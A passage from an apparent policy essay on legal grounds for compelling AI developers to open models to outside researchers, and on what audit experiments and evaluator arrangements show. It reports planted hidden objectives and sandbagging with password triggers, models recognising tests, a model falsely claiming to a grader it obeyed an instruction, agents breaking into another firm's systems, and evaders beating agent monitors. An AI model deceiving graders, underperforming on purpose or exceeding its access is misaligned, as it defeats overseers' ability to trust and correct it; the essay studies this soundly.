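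The Ninth Circuit disagreed. Drug makers work in a heavily regulated market, and Oregon law has allowed disclosure of secrets in the public interest for decades. A company that values its secrets more than its Oregon sales can leave the state. The judges saw some force in the objection that this isn't much of a choice. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit that justified making growers hand over 47 percent of their crop. But the Ninth Circuit noted that the Supreme Court had distinguished the raisin requirement from laws that make sellers of hazardous substances disclose safety information.

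*Stolfi* is a limited victory for disclosure because the association challenged the whole exception in advance, so it had to show that no possible disclosure could be lawful. Companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by the end of 2023, and Oregon had not published any of them. A company would have a stronger case if the state had published its most valuable secret.

The ruling may not last either. PhRMA (2026), the association that lost, has petitioned the Supreme Court, saying the Ninth Circuit's reasoning means that drug makers can never bring a takings claim over their secrets. In June the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). Scherer (2026) points out that the case could affect disclosure laws in many regulated industries (*Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court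 raises trade secret disclosure questions*).

AI developers' legal position is somewhere between that of the tobacco companies and that of Monsanto. Nobody needs a federal licence to sell a chatbot in the United States, and AI doesn't have the long history of regulation that pesticides had by 1984. A developer would therefore rely on *Reilly*, while California would rely on *Stolfi*, which binds the federal trial courts in the districts where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

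### Medicine reports in Europe

European courts have been more willing to allow disclosure, at least for documents that a regulator already holds. PTC Therapeutics got EU approval for a Duchenne muscular dystrophy drug after submitting a clinical trial report. Another drug company asked the European Medicines Agency for the report under the EU's public access rules. In a parallel case, someone asked for toxicology reports on MSD Animal Health's flea and tick tablet for dogs. The agency decided to release the trial report and most of the toxicology reports after blacking out some passages. Both companies argued that the reports should stay entirely secret.

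The EU's Court of Justice ruled against PTC and MSD in January 2020. An agency may presume that some kinds of document are confidential, but the court held that it doesn't have to. The company must identify the passages whose release would harm it and explain how, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. PTC and MSD had mostly argued that a rival could learn something from the reports as a whole. The court's adviser, Advocate General Hogan, had recommended ruling for the companies in both cases.

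These judgments go further than a safety researcher needs, since anyone could ask for the reports, including competitors. But they don't give her access to a model. The agency had the reports because the companies needed its approval to sell, and a request for public documents covers only what a public body holds. If a regulator collected developers' safety tests, the judgments would help researchers get the results, but not the model weights.

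### The developers' objection at its strongest

*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) contains the most complete version of the objection. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asks a court to stop California from enforcing Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) against it. Since January 2026, that law has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics such as the data's sources, its size and how the developer cleaned it.

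xAI argues that its choice of data gives it an advantage over its rivals. It keeps the details from most of its own staff, and once it publishes them the advantage is gone for good. Customers can judge a model by using it, so the main readers of the summaries would be competitors. The company started work in 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, yet the law covers models released since January 2022. It also has no procedure for marking information as confidential. xAI quotes *Reilly*, which says a state that destroys trade secrets must show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

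xAI's most ambitious argument relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, without weighing the farmers' expectations or losses, because the state had given outsiders part of the owners' right to exclude people. xAI argues that a trade secret consists entirely of the right to exclude, so forced disclosure must be a taking too. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) writes that he knows of nobody who has won a trade secret case on that ground. In *Stolfi* the Ninth Circuit refused to go beyond the ordinary balancing test.

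The objection would be stronger against compelled access than against AB 2013. A rival would have obvious uses for a model's weights, whereas it is hard to say what it could do with a summary of xAI's data. Researchers who run experiments on a developer's servers also resemble the union organisers more than readers of a web page do, because they enter and use the property. A developer could add that no penalty would restore its position after a leak, and that a doctoral student who has spent a year studying its model may go to work for a competitor and can't forget what she learned.

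### Compelled speech

xAI's other main argument is that AB 2013 makes it speak. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, and it covers facts as well as opinions. If a court applies strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail. Information about a product for sale usually counts as commercial speech, for which a reasonable fit between the law and an important interest is enough. Oregon's drug price reports passed that test in *Stolfi*.

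Confidentiality doesn't remove the speech problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online companies to write confidential reports for the state on how their services might harm children. The court applied strict scrutiny, even though the public would never see the reports, because the state was making companies give opinions on a contested subject. A law that required developers to write essays on how dangerous their models are could face the same problem.

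Compelled access might avoid the compelled-speech objection, because the developer would have to open an interface and the researchers would do the writing. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools objected to a rule that cost their universities federal money if they didn't give military recruiters the same access to students as other employers. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the rule regulated the schools' conduct, not their speech. Hosting recruiters didn't imply that the schools agreed with them, and a developer could make it equally clear that it disagreed with critics it had to host.

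### Where xAI's case stands

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 on March 4, 2026, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports in detail. xAI had described what AI companies in general might want to hide, without saying that its own datasets were unusual or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". This resembles what went wrong for PTC and MSD, though xAI couldn't describe its secrets in a public filing without giving some of them away. Courts usually handle that problem with sealed documents.

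Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets. He thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, and he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its speech claim. But to block a law before trial, a company has to show that it is likely to win.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that there was no decision as of November 28, that Bernal has paused the case in his court, and that developers still have to post their summaries. One of the appeal judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes its brief on California's side, which argues that governments need substantial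 leeway to require accurate information about products. The appeal is only about whether to block the law for now, so a ruling either way would leave the main constitutional questions open.

Hattingh doubts that a summary would reveal much. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted theirs, and a company can say that it filters its data without explaining how. He concedes to xAI that the public's interest in training data is less obvious than its interest in, say, food ingredients, and that disclosure to a regulator might satisfy some of that interest without publication.

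### Access under a duty of secrecy

Researchers bound to secrecy could inspect a model without making its secrets public. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court said that a company loses its property in a trade secret if it tells people who are "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information". Sharing it with people who have that obligation leaves the secret intact. Developers depend on this rule to let their engineers, and the cloud companies that run their models, work with the weights.

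The First Circuit applied a similar distinction three years after *Reilly*. Maine had required pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for health plans, to tell their clients about conflicts of interest and payments from drug makers. Clients couldn't pass on information that the managers marked confidential. In *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005), the court rejected the managers' takings claim. The controlling opinion relied heavily on how closely governments regulate health care, so confidentiality alone might not have been enough to save the law. Still, the same court that had struck down the cigarette rules allowed Maine to compel disclosure to private parties.

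Keeping what researchers see secret would not fully answer *Cedar Point*, because California lost that case even though the union organisers published nothing. But the Supreme Court allowed for health and safety inspections, and for access that an owner grants as a condition of a benefit such as a permit. It also distinguished places already open to the public. A rule against closing a paying customer's account because of her research would limit how a business treats people it has let in. A rule requiring new white-box access would open something that was closed, so the access would need to qualify as a safety inspection or as a condition of a benefit.

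In *CDK Global v. Brnovich* (2021), the Ninth Circuit refused to block an Arizona law that required companies running record-keeping software for car dealers to let the dealers' chosen contractors connect to the software. The court didn't regard the law as a physical taking, which suggests that courts may not treat mandatory access to a computer interface like mandatory access to a farm. But the contractors were fetching the dealers' own data, and safety researchers have no comparable claim to a developer's weights.

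It is harder to decide what researchers may publish. Suppose the university group finds that a model stops recognising tests when the researchers suppress one of its internal patterns. They can report this without saying how the developer trained the model. But if the pattern came from an unusual training method that rivals would want to copy, the safety finding and the trade secret partly overlap. A veto would let the developer block unfavourable findings by calling them confidential. The European medicines cases offer a better procedure, in which the company proposes deletions and gives a reason for each, and a public body decides.

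An access law would also need its own penalties for revealing trade secrets. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for US federal employees to reveal them without authority, but it doesn't cover professors. An access law would probably also need limits on working for competitors, similar to the 1978 pesticide law's bar on giving data to multinational producers.

### What a law could look like

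If Congress passed a law letting the university group study activations remotely, the courts would be more likely to uphold it under these rulings if it had four features. The first would be easy to include.

Advance notice would put developers in the position Monsanto was in after 1978. If the law covered only models released at least a year after it passed, no developer could say it had built those models expecting complete secrecy. Researchers would not wait long for covered models, since OpenAI is retiring GPT-5 from its standard API sixteen months after releasing it. Some training secrets carry over from one model to the next, so notice wouldn't answer every claim. Hattingh argues that AI companies' expectations are still forming, and that rules will be harder to change once the companies have built their strategies around secrecy.

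A condition of market entry would do most to justify compelled access if the developer got a real benefit in return. A licence to sell the most capable models would be close to the registration in *Monsanto*, but a much larger intervention than an access law. Congress could instead attach access to federal contracts, though a developer could avoid the requirement by giving up government customers. Merely stating that access is a condition of doing business might be enough under *Stolfi* but probably not under *Reilly*.

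Confidentiality does the most to limit the developer's loss, so it also makes the fourth feature, payment, affordable. The Constitution allows the government to take property if it pays, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003) that the payment covers what the owner loses rather than what the public gains. The owners in that case had lost nothing, so the state owed them nothing. The government might owe a developer only for some computing time and a few engineers' salaries if a supervised study leaks nothing, but it could owe most of the company's value if the model's weights are published.

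In *Monsanto*, and in the Ninth Circuit's ruling in the raisin case, the state's position was strongest where the secret concerned a hazard to the public. The deadliness of cigarettes was undisputed, but Massachusetts couldn't show that publishing their recipes would do much to reduce the harm. A legislature that wanted to compel access to the internals of AI models would need evidence that inspecting them finds dangers that black-box testing misses.

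## Controlled experiments: what deeper access lets researchers find

In January 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* made the first full case that inspecting a model finds dangers that black-box testing misses. Its main argument is that a tester can show a problem exists by finding a prompt that makes the model misbehave, but can't show that there is no problem, because she can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts.

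The paper's example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, she can compare as many of its answers to conservatives and liberals as her budget allows. With white-box access, she can also check whether the model's activations differ between the two groups. If they don't, the model has no information with which to favour either side, which is better evidence than thousands of even-handed answers. In a capable model, though, they almost certainly will differ, because the model has processed what the user wrote. She would then have to find out whether the difference affects the answers, which is harder.

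The paper surveyed existing methods and didn't run an experiment comparing levels of access. Researchers have since run such experiments, mostly by planting a flaw in a model and testing whether people or AI agents can find it with different tools. The results support the claim for some tasks and contradict it for others.

### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams investigate a model without telling them what was wrong with it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reused this model and describe how the flaw got there:

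1. The trainers added fake documents to the model's training text. These described an invented Oxford paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. (A reward model is a program that scores a model's answers during training.) The biases ranged from a liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

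To win, a team had to find the objective behind habits like the chocolate, which was to get high scores from the scoring program.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the team with only API access failed, while access to the weights and training data led to success.

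This result is the most favourable to white-box access, but it combines access to the model's internals with access to its training data. The training data contained the fake documents, so a team could find the answer by searching the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this task relied crucially on the training data. A law that opened a model's activations but not its training data might not have helped the losing team much.

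Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the task many times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent solved the task 13 percent of the time under realistic conditions, and that pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to solving it. The main interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can label. But it worked only if the text it was trained on included the fake documents, so it may have been little more than another way to search the data.

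Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two kinds of access with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. It uses two copies of the model under study, one that learns to describe an activation in words and another that learns to rebuild the activation from that description. The researchers trained the tool on ordinary text without any of the fake documents. Agents with this tool and chat access to the model could identify the hidden objective without seeing any training data, whereas a sparse autoencoder trained on the same ordinary text didn't help.

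I think this is the best evidence that a model's internals can reveal a planted objective on their own, but it has some weaknesses. The tool found the objective at one depth in the model but not at a later one, and it didn't help agents find many more of the individual habits. The experimenters had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from internals, because they thought earlier rules had undervalued it.

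A researcher whose interface only returned activations couldn't build the tool, because building it starts with two copies of the model. To let her use this method, an access law would have to require the developer to supply the tool or let her train it on the developer's servers.

### Fifty-six planted flaws

AuditBench tests whether such results hold for other flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They made four versions of the model for each behaviour, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour to teach it, and either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

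Agents that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The most successful tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0 percent. It gave the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, while a second model supplied many different openings. Two similar tools, which made the model write the user's next message or continue a reply the tester had started, reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent.

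White-box tools did worse. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised agents' average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

Part of the problem was how the agents used the tools. One model had learned to cheat on programming tests, and the sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agents still asked the model generic questions about puzzles. Another tool altered activations to make models more honest, but it made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 percent. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a good interpretability group might do better.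 But AuditBench's best results came without white-box access, and anyone who cites it in support of making that access compulsory has to explain why.

Results varied widely between flaws, which the averages don't show. Agents that could only chat found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder they found it in 8, and with an activation oracle in 14. A black-box tool found it in 15. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes an oracle as a language model trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may only be reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that, in which case the tester could have read the text instead.

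*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with models trained to keep a secret, such as the user's gender. In two of its three settings, writing the start of the model's reply or making the model write the user's side of the conversation uncovered the secret more than 90 percent of the time. Interpretability tools helped less. Black-box methods can also fail completely. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that five such methods never detected a planted loyalty unless the testers knew whom the model served.

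However, the successful black-box tools need more than an ordinary account. Cywiński and colleagues say that making a model finish a user's message requires non-standard access, because a normal API lets customers write only their own side of the conversation. A developer could give researchers this access without showing them any activations, so the trade secret objection would be much weaker than it is for white-box access.

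### Models that hide what they can do

Regulators and developers often judge how dangerous a model is by testing its abilities, so a model could mislead them by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could detect it. The work came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

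One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes (small classifiers trained to spot deception in a model's activations). It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. The probes flagged one sandbagger, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them.

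The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored every sandbagger's full performance. It also improved some of the honest models, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. That may be enough for a tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could become, because she can measure its abilities after fine-tuning. But she needs a correct answer to train on, and answers from other tests didn't work. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) has a similar limit, because it needs examples of the bad behaviour the tester is looking for.

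Developers can offer fine-tuning without revealing weights or activations. Researchers testing for hidden abilities may therefore gain more if fine-tuning services like OpenAI's return than if they get a new right to inspect activations.

### When outputs are enough

Goyal and colleagues compared the value of deeper access with that of more queries and more computing power. In their first task, an auditor estimates how much a model's average predictions differ between two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's analysis program was reasonably large, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is a property of the model's outputs. People who test for this kind of bias would gain more from higher rate limits than from white-box access.

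Access mattered much more in the second task, which was to detect a developer that cheats by reporting the model's answer to a different question. An auditor who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, no matter how many queries she made. The auditor did best with the deepest access, probably because the layers nearest the input still carried information about which question the model had received. The models were tiny, with five inputs, but the problem is relevant to any audit of a developer the auditor doesn't trust.

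The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. Auditors were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts and no activations, they averaged 0.90. With activations from one layer, they scored 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Activations from other layers added almost nothing, so a developer could provide most of the benefit by sharing those from a single layer. But when the experimenters tried the detectors on new kinds of lies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More access sometimes made this worse, perhaps because the detectors had learned the details of one kind of lie.

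The benefit of deeper access also depends on whether the model's explanations of its decisions are accurate. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. Some models gave the true reason for their decisions, some gave a false one and some gave none. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they were false or missing, the best tools, which used gradients, raised the accuracy of predictions about the models' decisions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods gave no reliable benefit. Similarly, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that, among models with planted medical biases, black-box auditing worked best on those whose written reasoning mentioned the bias most often.

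White-box access should therefore be most useful when researchers can't trust what a model says about itself. The safety case for access is mostly about such models, but in Pando the current tools added only a little.

### What Anthropic found before release

Anthropic has also used interpretability tools on its own models before release and found flaws that nobody had planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several cases.

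An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the model wrote anything in that language. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and found some with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. Ordinary testing had already found the behaviour, so examining the model's internals helped to explain a known problem.

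The results on test recognition come closer to showing something that behavioural tests had missed. The researchers looked for signs in Opus 4.6's activations that the model was treating a conversation as a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found such signs in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model's text never mentioned a test. In one scenario, the model could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced, but it declined. Its written reasoning in one transcript didn't mention suspecting a test, but the tool's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

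This finding weakens one of the main arguments for black-box audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that the results of these audits are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but they may not if the model can tell an audit from ordinary use.

The tool's descriptions are also sometimes false, and nobody can check them against what a model "believes". The researchers therefore checked whether the signs became more or less common when expected. More realistic test prompts generally made the signs less common, and altering the activations changed their frequency in the expected direction. Across the whole blackmail evaluation, however, references to a test appeared in the model's own text more often than the tool detected signs of one, partly because the tool sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

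In another case, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, in a task. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Anyone who read the program could have seen the false statement, but the tool's descriptions suggested that the model was trying to mislead a grader. Anthropic's system card for the model, a report that developers publish with a new release, has a long section on the model's internals, including cases in which it covered up wrongdoing.

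These cases support white-box research more clearly than they support giving outsiders white-box access. Anthropic built the tool, used it on its own models and chose which cases to publish. The university group in the earlier example wants to know whether a closed model recognises tests, and Anthropic has investigated that question for Opus 4.6. The group's best argument for access is that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the study, and that another developer might never run such a study or might not publish the result.

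### Could open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

Developers can object that researchers don't need closed models for this work, because anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect all of it. The objection has some legal support, since Ross lost in the Third Circuit partly because it could have used other material.

Most of the experiments in this section used open-weight models, but the methods can often be used on closed ones. Attacks developed on open models can also work on closed models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* reports that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on an open model.

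The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. That delay is a modest drawback when studying a general question, such as whether language models can recognise tests without saying so. It is more serious if a danger appears first in the most capable models, since people will be using those models while researchers wait for comparable open-weight ones.

Many researchers work on much older models. AuditBench and the sandbagging experiment both used Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. Zhong and colleagues chose a small version of Google's Gemma 2 partly because interpretability tools for it already existed. Access to closed models wouldn't solve this by itself, because someone would still have to build the tools for each model.

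Findings carry over from one model to another less reliably than methods do. In the lie detection task, auditors who saw only the text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, another open-weight model. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral, so a regulator who had studied only Gemma would have underestimated an auditor's need for access to Mistral. AuditBench is even more discouraging, because tools that helped with one version of Llama made things worse with another, even though both versions started from the same weights. Results from Llama may well not hold for a different company's closed model.

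Also, some questions are about a particular model. The language switching in Opus 4.6 came from mistakes in its own training data, and nobody could have found them by studying Llama. Open-weight models are a good substitute for developing methods and studying language models in general, but a poor one for auditing a specific product. If the university group is asking whether this closed model recognises tests, it has a better answer to the necessity objection than Ross had.

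### What planted flaws can show about real ones

Experimenters who plant a flaw in a model know what the flaw is, so they can count how often each tool finds it. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with a real model, nobody knows whether she missed something.

But planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it that is relatively easy to interpret. Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier draft, where white-box tools looked unrealistically good at finding a secret word. The effect went away after they mixed unrelated conversations into the training data.

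Planted flaws may also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to do badly, so the models could do so without writing out a plan that an investigator could read. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says that results can vary significantly with how the experimenters trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool that works on planted behaviours also works on natural ones.

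Zhong and colleagues argue that failures are still informative, because a tool that works poorly on a simple rule in a small model is unlikely to work well in a real audit. That is a fair point about the tools they tested, but it is weaker evidence about access in general, since tools improve. On the model from the four-team contest, the natural language autoencoder succeeded where the sparse autoencoder failed, and both needed the same access to activations.

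Most of these contests also made the auditor's job easier by guaranteeing a flaw to find. Every AuditBench model had one. The sandbagging experiment did include models that weren't sandbagging, but the investigators wrongly flagged all of them in the first round. A real audit could wrongly flag a harmless product too, so an access law should let the developer see the evidence and respond before researchers publish.

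None of these experiments gave independent groups different levels of access to the same unmodified commercial model and compared their findings. Such a comparison would be the most direct test of whether a law should require white-box access. It currently requires the developer's consent, so a legislature that wants this evidence may have to order a limited trial first.

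## Surveys and case reports: the access companies grant by choice

Developers can give outside researchers access voluntarily, and if they already gave it to enough people on good enough terms, compelled access would add nothing. Since 2024, voluntary access has become much deeper for a handful of evaluators, some of whom now work on site at the companies. Ordinary researchers with API accounts have about the same access as in 2024, or less, because developers have been withdrawing fine-tuning and output probabilities.

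### What researchers complained about before 2025

In 2023 Bucknall and Trager reviewed which kinds of access published safety research had used, and interviewed AI researchers about what they needed. They found that too little access often limited the work, but that needs differed a lot between fields. They recommended research APIs that would give each project the minimum access it needs. Their review of published papers is biased because researchers publish the studies they were able to do, so a form of access that no company offered would hardly show up. The interviews partly make up for this.

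*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies. It reports that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into the most sensitive flaws in their models. Some companies ran access programs for researchers, but the paper calls these an inadequate substitute for independent access because they were underfunded, admitted a narrow range of people and could favour researchers who shared the company's outlook.

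The paper also reports that the terms led many researchers to wait and see what happened to the first person to try a method. Some might choose tamer topics, such as text rather than images, or share a finding only with close contacts because they didn't know whether they could publish it. The paper describes a "strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an application, while people without connections sometimes heard nothing back.

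These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so there is essentially no sample. The paper's example of a suspended account comes from Gary Marcus and Reid Southen, and Southen is one of its authors. Such reports are good evidence of how access goes wrong but very little evidence of how often it does. The Register of Copyrights considered a similar record in 2024 and accepted that researchers met obstacles, but not that section 1201 caused them.

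### Two kinds of safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows their rules for disclosing flaws (a legal safe harbor), and not to suspend or restrict researchers' accounts for that research (a technical safe harbor). With only the legal promise, a researcher could still lose her account halfway through a study.

The paper takes its definition of good faith from the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research, but widens it to cover research on any behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids. A developer would still have to tell researchers from criminals. The paper suggests that the developer could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who gets a protected account, or keep suspending accounts itself but give reasons and hear appeals. The first option is closer to a research exception, because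 someone other than the owner decides who counts as a researcher.

Both promises would protect black-box testing, so they correspond to the first three of the five steps of legal help, but neither would give anyone access to a model's activations.

### What changed in 2025

In 2025 Klyman, Longpre and colleagues still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same people, borrows from the way security researchers report bugs. It proposes that researchers report AI flaws on a standard form, and that companies run reporting programs that accept more than security bugs and protect the people who report them. It also proposes a shared system for passing reports on, since a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's.

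Developers adopted this unevenly. In November 2025, OpenAI published a policy for giving public reference numbers to flaws that outsiders report (OpenAI, 2025). It covers technical security vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data. That would include a flaw that made ChatGPT reveal another customer's files, but not a tendency to write worse references for people with foreign names, although the second problem might matter to more people.

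OpenAI's invited evaluators had much better access than either of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5, some with fewer safeguards, and let several organisations read the model's raw reasoning. In return, according to contract excerpts in the same post, testers had to submit their work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication" and treat anything they discovered by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit its reasons for withholding approval.

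Companies also described their practices in surveys by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) released in July, evaluators could send more queries than ordinary customers, but their queries were still capped. One answer about logging was that evaluators could ask for what they type not to be retained, if that was technically feasible. The survey's method favours the companies, though. In the introduction to its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the institute invites each company to "showcase" its practices to the panel that will grade it.

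### METR's desks at Anthropic

Anthropic's current arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, grew out of smaller ones. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR corrected the impression that it was an auditor, saying it had never meant to claim it had "audited anything". When it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage by AI models, METR saw existing internal documents, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the full report and described five redactions in the public version.

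METR has also used its access to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026 it found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research (METR, 2026). METR wrote a second review to reflect the corrections it expected, but recommended that readers consult the original. Its *Updates* page lists two exercises in which evaluators spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

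Reviews like these start from what the company has written or built. In September 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued that evaluators should have the same access as employees. That summer OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also cause harm inside the company months before its release, and the risk depends partly on how well the company watches it.

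In October Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly that kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The METR staff have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own findings, which Anthropic can't veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

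Other evaluators, including SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face. Anthropic says it looks for expertise and independence, so an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture is an odd fit for the second criterion. It doesn't need Anthropic's money to survive, but its business includes helping companies deploy AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges there that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there is no settled way to pay for them.

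### What the public didn't get to see

METR's first large study from inside Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August 12. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and employees' use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

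METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. One published measure, based on benchmark scores, put the speed-up at 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

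Readers can dispute those figures because METR published them, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and say when they depended on redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, which makes it more important for someone else to be able to examine it.

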